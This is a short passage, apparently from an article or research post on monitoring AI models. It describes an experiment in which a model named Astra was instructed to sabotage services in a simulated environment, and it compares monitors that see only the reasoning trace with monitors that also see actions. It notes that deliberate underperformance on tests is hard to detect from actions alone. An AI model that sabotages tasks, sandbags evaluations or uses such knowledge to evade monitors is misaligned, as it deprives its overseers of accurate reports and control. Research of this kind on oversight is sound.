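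Masking the trace leaves the model's actions visible. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage its services in a simulated environment, monitors with access to the actions did much better than those with only the trace. A specialized monitor with access to everything caught almost all of the successful sabotage. Masking should therefore matter most for behaviour that actions alone don't reveal, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, where a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have solved the problem.
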